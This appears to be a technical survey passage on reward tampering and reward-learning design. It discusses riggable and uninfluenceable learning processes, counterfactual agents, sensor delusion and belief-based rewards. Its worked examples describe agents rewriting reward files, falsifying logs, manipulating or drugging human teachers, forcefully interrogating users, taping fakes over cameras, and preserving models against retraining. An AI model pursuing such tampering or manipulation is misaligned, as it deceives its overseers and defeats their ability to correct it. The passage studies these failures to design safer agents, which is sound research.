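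The TI-ignoring agent also depends on an imaginary boundary. It plans as if its present reward function would control all its later actions, as it would if nothing in the world could change that function. The design requires this even if the agent knows the assumption is false. Training would have to produce an agent that keeps planning this way. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that Q-learning, which values a step by the best action available next, may naturally produce TI-ignoring agents. Some versions of SARSA, which uses the action the agent actually takes next, may produce TI-considering ones.

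### Three missing arrows

Each of the three conditions on the reward function corresponds to arrows missing from the influence diagram. The 2016 paper grouped the conditions as modification independence. Everitt and colleagues separated them in 2021 and noted that in many settings they may not fully hold.

The reward function is private if no arrow leads from Θₜ to a later state. It is not private if other people or programs can read it and respond to it. Suppose the agent is about to play a one-off game with another program. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The other program reads the agent's reward function and cooperates only if that function favours cooperation. The agent's present function counts only the agent's own payoff, so it favours defection. If the agent leaves the function unchanged, both programs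 defect and the agent gets 1.

A TI-considering agent can rewrite its reward function to favour cooperation. It predicts that its later self will then cooperate and get 3, which is better than 1 by its present function. A TI-ignoring agent has an even stronger incentive, because it expects to defect while the other program cooperates, for a payoff of 5. In fact, after the rewrite it cooperates and gets 3. Both agents deliberately change their reward functions even though they judge the future by the present one. Everitt and colleagues mention the general possibility that an agent might change its function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. Hiding the function from the other program would remove the incentive, but that requires a boundary. Even if nobody reads the function, it can fail to be private because of the hardware it runs on.

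The reward function is uninformative if an agent that knows the present state and its action can learn nothing more about the next state from the reward functions so far. The diagram represents this condition by having no arrow from the intended reward function to the states. Suppose a delivery robot does not know whether a bridge is open, but the user does. If the robot scrambles its reward function, the user will enter a new one, and will include a penalty for the bridge route only if the bridge is closed. A TI-considering robot then has a reason to scramble the function just to learn from the replacement whether the bridge is open. A TI-ignoring agent that also assumes it will never see its later reward functions does not have this incentive, so its guarantee does not need this condition.

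The reward function is state-based if the reward for a time step depends only on the state at that step, and not on which reward function is then in force. No arrow leads from Θₜ to a reward that the agent calculates with an earlier function Θₖ. A well-meaning designer who wants the agent to welcome correction could easily break this condition by adding a bonus each time the user corrects a parameter. On the rocks and diamonds board, the rock parameter is three moves from the user tile. Once the diamond is in the goal area, the present reward function gives the agent a reason to tamper by walking to the rock parameter, flipping it, and returning to the user for another bonus.

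A penalty for any change to the function also breaks the condition, because it would give even a TI-ignoring agent a reason to avoid the user. The 2016 theorem shows that a realistic agent does not need such a penalty, and Everitt and colleagues add that it might block useful changes, such as faster code.

### What still has to be intact

Under these conditions, an agent with full access to the file that will hold its reward function tomorrow still has no reason to rewrite it for an easier reward, so the file does not need a boundary to protect it. But the agent has to know which of its actions would rewrite the file. The 2016 theorem assumes that it does, and the paper leaves the case in which the agent must learn this to future work.

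The agent's current reward function must also be intact. Everitt and colleagues concede that an agent at time k might wish it could tamper with Θₖ, but reply that it cannot, because Θₖ comes before the action Aₖ. This argument works because the model divides time into steps. On a real computer, choosing an action takes time, and the planner may run the reward program thousands of times before it decides. If anything can alter the program during that time, the agent may score different plans with different functions instead of a single present one.

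An agent may also tamper with the function's inputs, as with the delusion box. The chess agent will not set its utility function to 1, but Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule out the agent changing the chessboard program to get high rewards without winning.

The theorem also assumes that the agent plans perfectly. A realistic agent protects its goal by correctly predicting what a rewritten version of itself would do. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the result fails for agents that plan imperfectly. The paper covers agents that sometimes choose a suboptimal action, are not perfectly aligned with human values, have an inaccurate model of the environment, or discount the future wrongly. Self-modification can make their performance deteriorate exponentially, and an agent that started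 out aligned can gradually become misaligned. If each rewrite reduced the agent's performance by just 1%, for example, about 37% would be left after 100 rewrites.

Unlike a bad chess move, whose effects end with the game, a mistake in rewriting the planner affects every later decision, including decisions about further rewrites. The agent's preference for its present goal cannot correct the mistake if the planner it uses to pursue that goal is faulty. Influence diagrams do not help much either. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2019, it is hard to model a system that starts out as an agent and becomes less goal-directed through self-modification or accidental breakage.

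Finally, the agent's chosen actions must be the only way its computation affects the world. The planner scores the consequences of the actions it considers, but not the effects of the planning itself. Suppose the agent logs the plans it is comparing, and the user reads the log and changes the reward function in response. The log then gives the agent a second way to affect the world, which a proof about its chosen actions does not cover.

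## When is a reward-learning process beyond the agent's influence?

On the rocks and diamonds board, neither current-reward-function agent seeks correction. A designer might prefer an agent that knows it is still learning its reward function, treats what people tell it as evidence, and plans for what it will learn. But such an agent can also choose what it learns, and it may choose whatever leaves it with a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

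In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues work out when an agent can influence its reward-learning process. They study agents that pursue a reward function while still learning it. A learning process is uninfluenceable if its result depends only on facts about the environment, and unriggable if its expected result is the same whatever policy the agent follows.

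### Histories, environments and the learning rule

The agent takes n actions and receives an observation after each. The full record, hₙ = a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ, is a complete history. An environment μ gives the probability of each next observation, given the history so far and the latest action. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior ξ, which assigns a probability to each candidate environment, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

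A reward function R gives one score to each complete history. The learning process ρ gives the probability of each reward function after each complete history:

P(R | hₙ, ρ).

Any rule that supplies these probabilities counts as a learning process, even a rule that adopts whatever reward function the agent writes down for itself. The value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σ P(hₙ | π, ξ) × Σ P(R | hₙ, ρ) × R(hₙ),

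where the first sum runs over complete histories and the second over reward functions. The agent works out how likely each history is under π, which reward function it would have learned by the end, and how that reward function scores the history. As with a plain reward maximiser, an action can raise the value either by leading to a history that scores better or by changing which reward function does the scoring.

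Armstrong and colleagues define unriggability using the average of the reward functions that ρ might return after a history, weighted by their probabilities. The process ρ is unriggable for the prior ξ if, from any partial history, the expected value of this average is the same for every policy. The agent can still expect to learn something, but it cannot expect to push the result in a direction it chooses.

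To be uninfluenceable, a process must meet a stricter condition. There must be a rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, and ρ must agree with it after every complete history:

P(R | hₙ, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | hₙ, ξ),

where the sum runs over environments. The history now matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. In the causal diagram, the reward function depends on the environment and no longer on the history, so no path leads to it from the agent's policy.

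Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. A Bayesian agent's expected future beliefs about the environment equal its current beliefs, whatever policy it follows. The rule η uses those beliefs to compute an average reward function as a weighted sum, so the expected value of that average reward function does not depend on the policy either.

### Asking a parent for career advice

In the paper's main example, a child takes a single action, asking either the mother or the father whether to become a banker or a doctor. The parent answers "banker" or "doctor", and the child adopts the matching reward function, R_B or R_D. Becoming a banker is easier, so R_B gives 10 for every history and R_D gives 1.

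There are four environments, one for each pair of answers the parents might give. The table shows three priors the child might hold over these environments.

| What the child believes | Value of asking the mother | Value of asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | unriggable but influenceable |
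| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | riggable |

If the parents agree, η assigns R_B to the environment in which both say "banker" and R_D to the one in which both say "doctor". The child can learn which environment it is in by asking either parent. If the child knows that the parents will give different answers, it chooses its reward function by choosing whom to ask.

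When all four pairs are equally likely, the child cannot push the result towards banking, because each parent is as likely to give one answer as the other. Armstrong and colleagues prove by contradiction that the process is still influenceable:

1. Suppose that a suitable η exists, and that the child asks the mother and hears "banker". The father's answer could still be either, so two environments remain equally likely. The child adopts R_B with certainty, so η must give R_B a probability of 1 in both.
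2. Now suppose that the child asks the father and hears "doctor". Again two environments remain, and by the same reasoning η must give R_D a probability of 1 in both.
3. The environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" appears in both steps. No rule can give two different reward functions a probability of 1 in the same environment, so there is no suitable η.

In that environment, the child's choice of parent determines its career. The child cannot exploit this, but only because it does not know which parent would give which answer.

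*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a follow-up post, considers what happens if the child loses some of that ignorance by finding one parent's diary before asking. Suppose the mother's diary makes the child 90% sure that she would say "banker". Asking her is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, while asking the father is still worth 5.5, so the process has become riggable. If the parents had agreed on an answer beforehand, the diary would change the child's expectations about both of them equally. The post concludes that an unriggable but influenceable process will generally become riggable once the agent can gain extra information.

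Giving the agent a new ability can also make a reward-learning process influenceable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns reward for admitting users to the secret part of a forum if they know the password. The process stays uninfluenceable if the bot can also seek out users and ask them for the password. But a bot that can send messages can also tell a user the password while nominally asking for it, then collect the reward when the user types it in.

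The child uses the same rule in every row of the table, so whether the process is uninfluenceable depends on the child's beliefs as well as the rule. A child who wrongly believes that its parents always agree has an uninfluenceable process by this definition, even though its choice of parent may determine the result. If the true environment is among those the agent considers possible, uninfluenceability guarantees that the agent cannot affect what it learns. Otherwise, it guarantees only that the agent does not expect to affect the result and so has no reason to try.

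### A chess player that prefers to lose

An unriggable learning process can also let an agent reverse its objective. In another of the paper's examples, a coin flip determines which side an agent will play at chess. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and its reward function gives 1 if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and its reward function gives 1 minus the reward that the first function would give. Before the flip, the agent can take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides.

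Whether or not the agent swaps the two reward functions, each has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent earns its reward when its own side loses, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If we ignore draws, an agent that would win half its games by trying earns 0.5 on average without the swap and close to 1 with it. The definition of unriggable constrains the average reward function, but doesn't ensure that the agent gets the right reward function for the side it plays.

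The later paper *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) calls a reward "uninfluenceable" if every policy leads to the same probabilities for how the reward function develops as doing nothing would. The swap leaves those probabilities at one half each, so the chess player's reward still meets this definition.

### Making an unriggable process uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable process with the same expected reward function after every history. The uninfluenceable process may need a different set of environments, with a new prior that gives observations the same probabilities as before. Every policy has the same value under both processes, so the same policies are optimal.

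For the child who considers all four pairs of answers equally likely, one such process uses these reward functions:

- If both parents would say "banker", it is 1.5 × R_B − 0.5 × R_D.
- If both would say "doctor", it is 1.5 × R_D − 0.5 × R_B.
- If they would disagree, it is 0.5 × R_B + 0.5 × R_D.

When the mother says "banker", the child is equally unsure whether the father would agree. The average of the first and third functions is R_B, as in the original process. The new process learns a fixed fact about the parents, but nobody who wanted career advice would have chosen these reward functions.

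In some cases, the theorem also requires environments that cannot exist. Suppose both parents write down their answers, the child chooses whose answer to follow, and then it sees both answers. The child then knows which of the four environments it is in, so an uninfluenceable process on those four would have to give the same reward function whichever parent the child chose. To avoid this constraint, Armstrong and colleagues add twelve environments in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. The effects of these environments cancel out, so the child's predictions stay the same.

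We can redescribe the chess example in a similar way. Suppose the colour the agent should want to win is fixed in advance, and the swap action changes how the coin lands and therefore which side the agent plays. Every observation has the same probability as before, and each history still gives the agent the same reward function as before. The process is now uninfluenceable, but the agent still takes the swap action and loses on purpose. The theorem therefore shows that the same behaviour can count as manipulating either the learning process or the environment, depending on how a modeller describes the agent's world, but it does not show that unriggable processes are safe.

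### Giving up reward under every reward function

A riggable process can make an agent do worse by every reward function it might learn. This happens to the child whose mother will say "banker" and whose father will say "doctor" if asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because it then learns the easier reward function and gets 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father would get it 1. Yet asking the father would have given one more point under either function, 10 instead of 9 under R_B and 1 instead of 0 under R_D.

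Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy sacrifices reward with certainty if some other policy is guaranteed to get a higher score under every reward function the agent could learn. They prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable learning process never sacrifices reward this way. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the optimal agent do so. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another but keeps the structure of the learning process, including how reward functions mix.

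The proof constructs such a relabelling. If a process is riggable, then at some point two actions, a and a′, lead to different average reward functions, R₁ and R₂. The relabelling makes every reward function score a′ exactly one point higher than a:

| | Score for a | Score for a′ |
|---|---|---|
| R₁, which the agent expects to learn after a | 1 | 2 |
| R₂, which the agent expects to learn after a′ | −1 | 0 |

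The agent expects a reward of 1 from a and 0 from a′, so it picks a, even though both reward functions score a′ higher. The theorem means that if a designer leaves a process riggable, only the particular reward functions can prevent such losses. It does not imply that every riggable process causes them with its original reward functions.

### The parents in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents by Q-learning in a gridworld four squares wide and three high. The father is one square west of the agent's starting position, and the mother is two squares east. Money lies directly north of the start and a stethoscope directly south, and reaching either ends the episode. R_B gives 10 for the money, R_D gives 1 for the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 per move. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward function. If it visits neither, its reward function is an equal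 mixture of R_B and R_D.

In each setting, they compared this standard agent with a counterfactual agent, whose correct reward function is the one the mother would name if the agent went straight to her. They also used the mother's answer to measure both agents' true performance.

| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Value by its own standard | True value | Counterfactual agent |
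|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, either answer equally likely | asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

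In the first setting, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but R_B only takes effect once the agent has asked her. It therefore makes a five-move trip, while the counterfactual agent makes one move. Going straight to the money would have been better under both reward functions, so the standard agent sacrifices reward with certainty.

In the second setting, the standard agent avoids learning. Asking either parent would leave it with R_D, which gives little reward. If it asks neither, it can count half of the 10 points for the money, which gives 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 after the penalty for moving. Under the correct reward function, the money is worth nothing, so the agent's reward is −0.1.

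In the third setting, the process is unriggable, and the standard agent asks the father only because he is closer. When the parents agree, it earns 5.2 on average. When they disagree, which happens half the time, it collects the wrong object and gets −0.3. Its overall average is therefore 2.45.

We can calculate all these values by counting moves, so the experiment mainly shows that an ordinary learning algorithm finds the strange policies the theory predicts. It does not show that the counterfactual agent has the better goal, because the experimenters chose the mother's answer as correct. If they had chosen the father's, the standard agent would have done better in the third setting.

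### What someone would have written

The counterfactual agent uses a general method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with three instructions about a reward function in an envelope:

- If the agent must maximise the reward function that someone wrote an hour ago, it cannot change the answer, so the process is uninfluenceable.
- If it must maximise the one that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own, so the process is highly riggable.
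- If it must maximise the one that would have been there in an hour had nobody switched it on, the process is uninfluenceable again. The agent can still write in the envelope, but this tells it nothing about what would otherwise have been there.

To apply the method, a designer picks a default policy π and takes any learning process ρ. In each environment μ, the default policy would produce certain histories with certain probabilities, and ρ would return certain reward functions after them. The new rule combines the two:

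P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ P(hₙ | π, μ) × P(R | hₙ, ρ).

The right-hand side depends on the environment and the default policy, but not on what the agent actually does. The agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in.

Everitt and colleagues analyse the same idea with causal influence diagrams. They describe an uninfluenceable process as one whose expected output does not depend on the agent's actions, which is closer to what Armstrong and colleagues call unriggable. But Armstrong and colleagues confirm that both designs that Everitt and colleagues propose meet the stricter definition.

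In the counterfactual design, the diagram has two copies of most variables, one for what actually happens and one for what would have happened under a safe default policy. The agent's rewards depend on the actual states and on the reward function from the hypothetical copy. Suppose the safe policy on the rocks and diamonds board is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the user would have set the reward function to favour diamonds, so it gathers diamonds.

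In the other design, direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward function itself, and treats what the user does or says as evidence about it. The agent cannot tamper with the intended function because that function is not stored anywhere in the system. The agent could still interfere with the user's data, so Everitt and colleagues adapt their earlier assumptions to require that the data be private and uninformative about how the world works, and that the rewards not depend on the data.

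Under these assumptions, every path in the diagram from the data to a reward passes through one of the agent's own actions, so the data can help the agent only by informing its choices. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a direct learner's only possible instrumental goal for the data is to make them more informative about the intended reward function. Under the same three assumptions as for a TI-considering agent, they also claim that the counterfactual agent's only possible instrumental goal for the implemented reward function is to make it more informative about what the function would have been under the safe policy.

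An agent that knows the user's corrections are trustworthy will therefore go to the user as soon as it can, even if that means a detour. But these claims are weaker than the one for TI-ignoring agents, because they allow an incentive to gather information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user. The learning process can remain uninfluenceable during the interrogation, because the agent is only trying to learn a fixed fact sooner.

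A direct learner also needs a rule for how likely each piece of data is under each possible intended reward function. It cannot learn this rule from experience because it never observes the intended function, so the designer has to supply it. One proposal assumes that the user acts more or less rationally towards the intended goal, but tampered data may not fit that assumption. For example, if the rule treats all input from the user's keyboard as the user's typing, an agent that accidentally bumps the keyboard will take the resulting input as evidence about the intended function. The agent has no incentive to bump the keyboard, because it expects the input to be accurate whether or not it does so, but it may still end up pursuing the wrong goal.

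A counterfactual agent avoids this problem if the process by which users make corrections is stable, learnable, and the same in the actual and hypothetical worlds. But it may ignore corrections that the user would not have made under the safe policy. For example, the agent might knock over a vase while fetching the diamond, and the user might respond by adding a penalty for broken objects. If the agent had followed the safe policy and stayed beside the user, the vase would not have broken and the user would not have added the penalty, so the agent may ignore it. Everitt and colleagues also note that both designs can require a lot of computation.

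*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) places the counterfactual design in a wider framework, in which designers mark some parts of the world as delicate, such as the reward function or a person's preferences, and remove the agent's incentive to control them. The paper notes that Everitt and colleagues also assume that the delicate part cannot directly influence the rest of the world, which is the privacy condition again.

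### Is there a fact to learn?

A reward-learning process is uninfluenceable only if some fact settles which reward function is right. An earlier post, *Uninfluenceable agents*, includes this in its definition by requiring all uncertainty about the reward function to come from uncertainty about the initial state of the world, either in the original model or in another model that is equivalent for counterfactual questions.

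A commenter on the post, sketching a pessimist's view, objects that people may form their ultimate values through reflection over time rather than have them from the start. An agent that treats those values as a historical fact would then learn the wrong ones. Another commenter replies that the values are already implicit in the algorithm that a person's brain runs. The first commenter later limits the objection to "ambitious" values, such as how the universe should be in the long run, as opposed to whether someone is having a nice time now.

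Even if the objection is right, the counterfactual method still gives the agent a fact to learn, namely what people would have said under the default policy. But the designer determines that fact by choosing the policy. If people would have formed better values with the agent's help than without it, a counterfactual agent whose default policy is to stay switched off would pursue the worse values.

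### Where the learning rule is stored

All these results treat ρ as a mathematical function. The agent can affect its inputs but not the function itself, because the model includes no program that computes ρ and no action that alters it. The model also assumes that the history is a faithful record of what the agent did and observed. The boundary therefore encloses the learning rule and the record, but not people or their answers.

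A real machine stores the rule somewhere. An extension of the parent example, which is not in the paper, shows what can change if the agent has access to the rule. Suppose the parents agree and each answer is equally likely, so the original process is uninfluenceable. A file holds the rule that the child should adopt the career its parent names. Before asking, the child can replace this rule with one that always returns R_B. At the end of the episode, the machine runs whatever rule is in the file and scores the history with the resulting reward function.

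If the child leaves the file alone, it expects

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5.

If it overwrites the file, it gets R_B whatever its parent says, and so expects

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10.

The child has the same beliefs about its parents in both cases and cannot change what they say, but it gains 4.5 by tampering. The counterfactual method does not help if its formula is in the same file, because the child can overwrite that formula too.

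This does not contradict the theorems. We could add the overwriting action to the history and define a larger learning process that returns R_B whenever the child takes that action. The definition correctly classes this larger process as riggable. But the larger process is also a fixed function, which now describes how the machine reads and runs the file. If the child can also alter the program that reads the file, we need a still larger process to describe that. However many times we enlarge the process, nothing in the model can change the outermost rule.

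The example holds for an agent that values a plan by the reward function that the stored rule will return later, but not for one that applies its present rule to each predicted history. According to the present rule, a child whose parent says "doctor" should adopt R_D whether or not it has overwritten the file. Such an agent has an expected reward of 5.5 either way, so it has no reason to overwrite the file. If overwriting reduced its expected reward by even 0.1, it would prefer to leave the file alone.

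Everitt and colleagues propose this remedy in a footnote, as a generalisation of current-reward-function optimisation. The agent should optimise the predicted output of its current learning process. A direct learner therefore has to apply its current learning rule to the data it would receive in each predicted future. Everitt and colleagues warn against scoring every future with the agent's best guess at the intended reward function from the data so far, which would produce a TI-ignoring agent with no incentive to learn more.

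The remedy also lets a designer combine the two approaches. Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that plans for corrections to its reward function but ignores changes to the learning process. If that process causes trouble, the user can replace it with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent has no reason to resist. But the conditions from the previous section now apply to the learning rule, which must stay intact and private.

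The agent could also falsify the record without changing the rule. If the child edits the log so that "doctor" reads "banker", the unchanged rule will return R_B.

### A fixed reward for smiles

A learning process that no agent can influence may still give the agent a reason to manipulate people. Suppose a process returns the same reward function after every history, and that function counts how often the teacher smiles. The process is uninfluenceable because η can assign that function to every environment. But the agent has a strong incentive to make the teacher smile by any means, including drugs.

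This objection does not refute the theorems, because they concern which reward function the agent learns, not what that function rewards. But it shows that "uninfluenceable" describes a narrower property than the word suggests. The usual worry about an agent that learns from people is that it will manipulate them. If the learning process is uninfluenceable, the agent has no reason to manipulate them to change the reward function it learns, but that function may itself reward manipulating them. To remove that incentive too, a designer would have to model the teacher's state of mind separately and make sure that the agent cannot gain by changing it.

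If people are easy to sway, a process for learning from their answers can be uninfluenceable only if the agent's prior includes a false belief about them. A designer could instead try to make that belief true by changing the environment, for example by recording people's answers before the agent starts.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it "will almost certainly be riggable". The designers must therefore settle a great deal rigorously in advance, even though they want the agent to learn its reward function partly because they could not specify it beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and modify.

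The other limit is the symbol grounding problem, which is how to connect a symbol in a program to the thing it stands for. To write a rule that the agent must ask a parent, a designer has to define "asking" and "parent". The parent example avoids this because its observations arrive already labeled "banker" or "doctor", and the agent knows who gave them. A robot would receive sound from a microphone. If its rule accepts any sound that resembles the mother's voice saying "banker", the robot can satisfy the rule by playing a recording.

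## Can the agent's beliefs replace a signal it could falsify?

An agent that leaves its reward function alone can still feed it false information. Everitt and colleagues show this on a second version of the rocks and diamonds board. The agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. One special tile adds a fake diamond to the view each time the agent visits it, and another adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. The view can hold up to four fakes, and trying to add a fifth clears them all.

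The board has one diamond, so an agent that fakes none can earn at most 1 per step. An agent that tapes four fake diamonds to its lens and then visits the goal area can earn up to 4 per step, if all four tiles it sees there belong to the goal area. This option brings the agent the most observed reward.

Everitt and colleagues write the observation as Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ), where Θᴼₜ describes how the features that matter for the task, such as the diamond's position, show up in the camera image. Designers expect this relationship to vary a little, for instance when the agent turns its head. Reward-input tampering means pushing the relationship outside the intended range. The definition has to refer to features that matter for the task, because a camera pointed at a photograph of a diamond still correctly shows what is in front of it.

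Current-reward-function optimisation does not solve this problem, because the present reward program also gives a high score to the view through a taped lens. The agent does need the same camera to find its way around, which discourages it from taping over the lens. If the reward function had a separate camera, the agent could cover that one and still see.

In principle, a reward function that depends on the whole history of actions and observations can avoid the problem. On this board, it could give reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and then stops, which delivers the diamond. But a designer who knows the right moves in advance could program them directly, so a useful reward function has to detect that the job is done, whatever moves the agent made.

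### Scoring the model instead of the image

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes computing utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then calculates utility from the state of that model. Hibbard compares this to a dog owner who cannot see their dogs but is content because they believe the dogs are resting in the kitchen. A film about happy dogs would not change this belief, because the owner knows it is a film.

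In one of Hibbard's examples, a variable in the environment keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random value. The agent guesses the next value and gets a utility of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. It normally observes the variable, but it can overwrite the observation with any value, as with a delusion box.

If the agent leaves the observation alone, it can guess correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it keeps overwriting the observation, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5, so it has no reason to overwrite it. An agent that compared its guess with the observation instead of the modelled variable could overwrite every observation to match its guess and score 1 each time.

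This works only because the agent accounts for its own actions. It has learned that an overwritten observation carries no information about the variable, so it must know when it has overwritten one. The environment also has to be partly unpredictable. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe the variable, so it loses nothing by overwriting its observations.

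The designer also has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests writing specifications, such as "John Smith" and his health, that the agent later matches to parts of the model. A specification may match the wrong part or nothing at all. Hibbard describes the result as a demonstration by examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents.

### Two codes for the same belief

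Everitt and colleagues turn this idea into claims about incentives. Their agent has a model, Θᴾᴹ, that predicts future observations from past ones and from the agent's actions. A belief state, Bₜ, summarises whatever in the history is relevant to those predictions. It could be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. The reward, R(Bₜ; Θᴿ), is a function of the belief state, so observations affect it only by changing what the agent believes.

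A belief state is a string of numbers, and its meaning depends on the model that produced it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One predictive model codes this belief as (0.9, 0.1), and another codes it as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose state 1 means that the diamond is in the goal area, and the reward function simply returns the first number:

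| What the agent believes | First model's code | Reward | Second model's code | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure the diamond is in the goal area | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 |
| 90% sure it is elsewhere | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 |

If the second model replaces the first, the agent starts earning reward for keeping the diamond out of the goal area, even though neither the board nor the reward program has changed. Tampering could cause this switch, but so could further training of the predictive model.

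As with changes to the reward function, the agent can either plan for this change or ignore it. Everitt and colleagues make a claim about each design, on the assumption that the reward function is fixed and the predictive model is private:

- A TI-considering agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model, because a later self with a different code would work towards something else.
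- A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its future predictive models, provided that it also assumes its later selves will not treat those models as information about the world.

The TI-considering agent may therefore resist training that would make its predictions more accurate, though it could accept it if someone adjusted the reward function to fit the new code. The TI-ignoring agent allows the training, but the designers then have to make that adjustment, or the reward function will misread every belief.

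Neither claim ensures that the reward function reads beliefs correctly. If it misreads some belief states, the agent may be able to earn reward by getting into them. Demski and Garrabrant raise a similar concern about agents that apply a utility function to predicted observations. Such agents have no incentive to seize a reward button, but wireheading could return if their object recogniser is only good on average. Everitt and colleagues reply that an agent with no reason to alter its model will keep a stable code for its beliefs, which designers can at least in principle learn to read.

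The agent's beliefs also have to include the facts the task depends on. A model trained to predict observations needs to track the diamond only if the diamond's position could affect a future observation. On the board it can, because the lens starts clear and the agent can always clear it again. If the tape were permanent and covered the whole view, the diamond's position would never affect what the agent sees, and the model could stop tracking it.

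### Treating reward as evidence

A belief-based reward function needs a designer who can read the agent's beliefs. Everitt and Hutter (2016) try to do without such a designer in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent starts out uncertain about the true utility function, u\*, and treats reward as evidence about it.

In their model, the agent takes one action, which leads to a state s. Someone who knows the true utility function observes s and sends the inner reward ř = u\*(s). The agent receives

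r = dₛ(ř),

where dₛ is the self-delusion function. With an intact sensor, dₛ returns its input unchanged. If the agent has rigged the sensor to report 1, dₛ returns 1 whatever the inner reward was.

Treating reward as evidence does not help by itself. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent that does this without further restrictions gives every action the same value as a plain reward maximiser would. In their chess example, the agent can reach a neutral position or lose the game. It considers two possible utility functions:

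| Utility function | Probability | Neutral position | Agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁, which is the true one | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The unrestricted agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report 1. Only u₂ gives a reward of 1 for losing, so the agent has manufactured evidence for u₂, the utility function that is easier to satisfy. It becomes certain that u₂ is correct, and by that standard it has achieved a utility of 1.

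Everitt and Hutter prevent this by comparing two predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will observe reward r in state s, given everything it knows about its sensors. C(r | s) is the probability of r according to the agent's beliefs about utility functions alone, as if the reward could not be falsified. An action is consistency-preserving if the two probabilities agree for every reward in every state the action might lead to. If the agent loses with a rigged sensor, B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while C assigns it only 1/3, so the agent may not rig the sensor.

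Their main theorem says that for an agent restricted to consistency-preserving actions, the value of an action reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s),

where the sum runs over states and utility functions. The observed reward has dropped out. The proof has three steps:

1. By Bayes' rule, the agent's new probability for u after seeing r is C(u) / C(r | s) if u(s) = r, and 0 otherwise.
2. To find what it expects to believe, the agent weights each of these results by B(r | s). For a consistency-preserving action, this equals C(r | s), so the two cancel.
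3. Each u gives exactly one reward in state s, so only C(u) remains. The agent expects its beliefs about the true utility function to stay the same on average, and cannot gain by trying to shift them.

Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the neutral position is worth 0, so the agent avoids losing. It can still learn from the reward it receives. In a toy experiment with 20 states and 10 utility functions, a reward maximiser always chose a state in which its sensor read the maximum of 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only among states with an intact sensor.

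The method's main attraction is that the designer does not have to list the actions that count as tampering. But B and C have to agree wherever the sensor is intact, and how to ensure this in general is an open problem. The restriction also permits some delusions. In the neutral position, an intact sensor is certain to give a reward of 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test there. Everitt and Hutter therefore assume that the agent will not damage its sensors unless it has a reason to. Their theorem covers one action and one reward, and they leave longer sequences to future work.

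The method fails if the agent gives enough weight to the hypothesis that the true utility is whatever its sensor reports. No observed reward can count against this hypothesis, as with Cohen and colleagues' camera, and the agent then has an incentive to rig the sensor. Everitt and Hutter suggest excluding utility functions of this kind or giving them low prior probability.

### The new place of the boundary

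All these designs allow the agent to reach its camera or reward sensor, but they require its beliefs and the rules for updating them to stay out of its reach. In Everitt and colleagues' equations, the next belief state depends only on the previous belief state, the latest action and observation, and the predictive model. The equations have no term for a memory fault or a program that overwrites the beliefs directly. The agent's actions can change later predictive models, but not the one it is using to plan.

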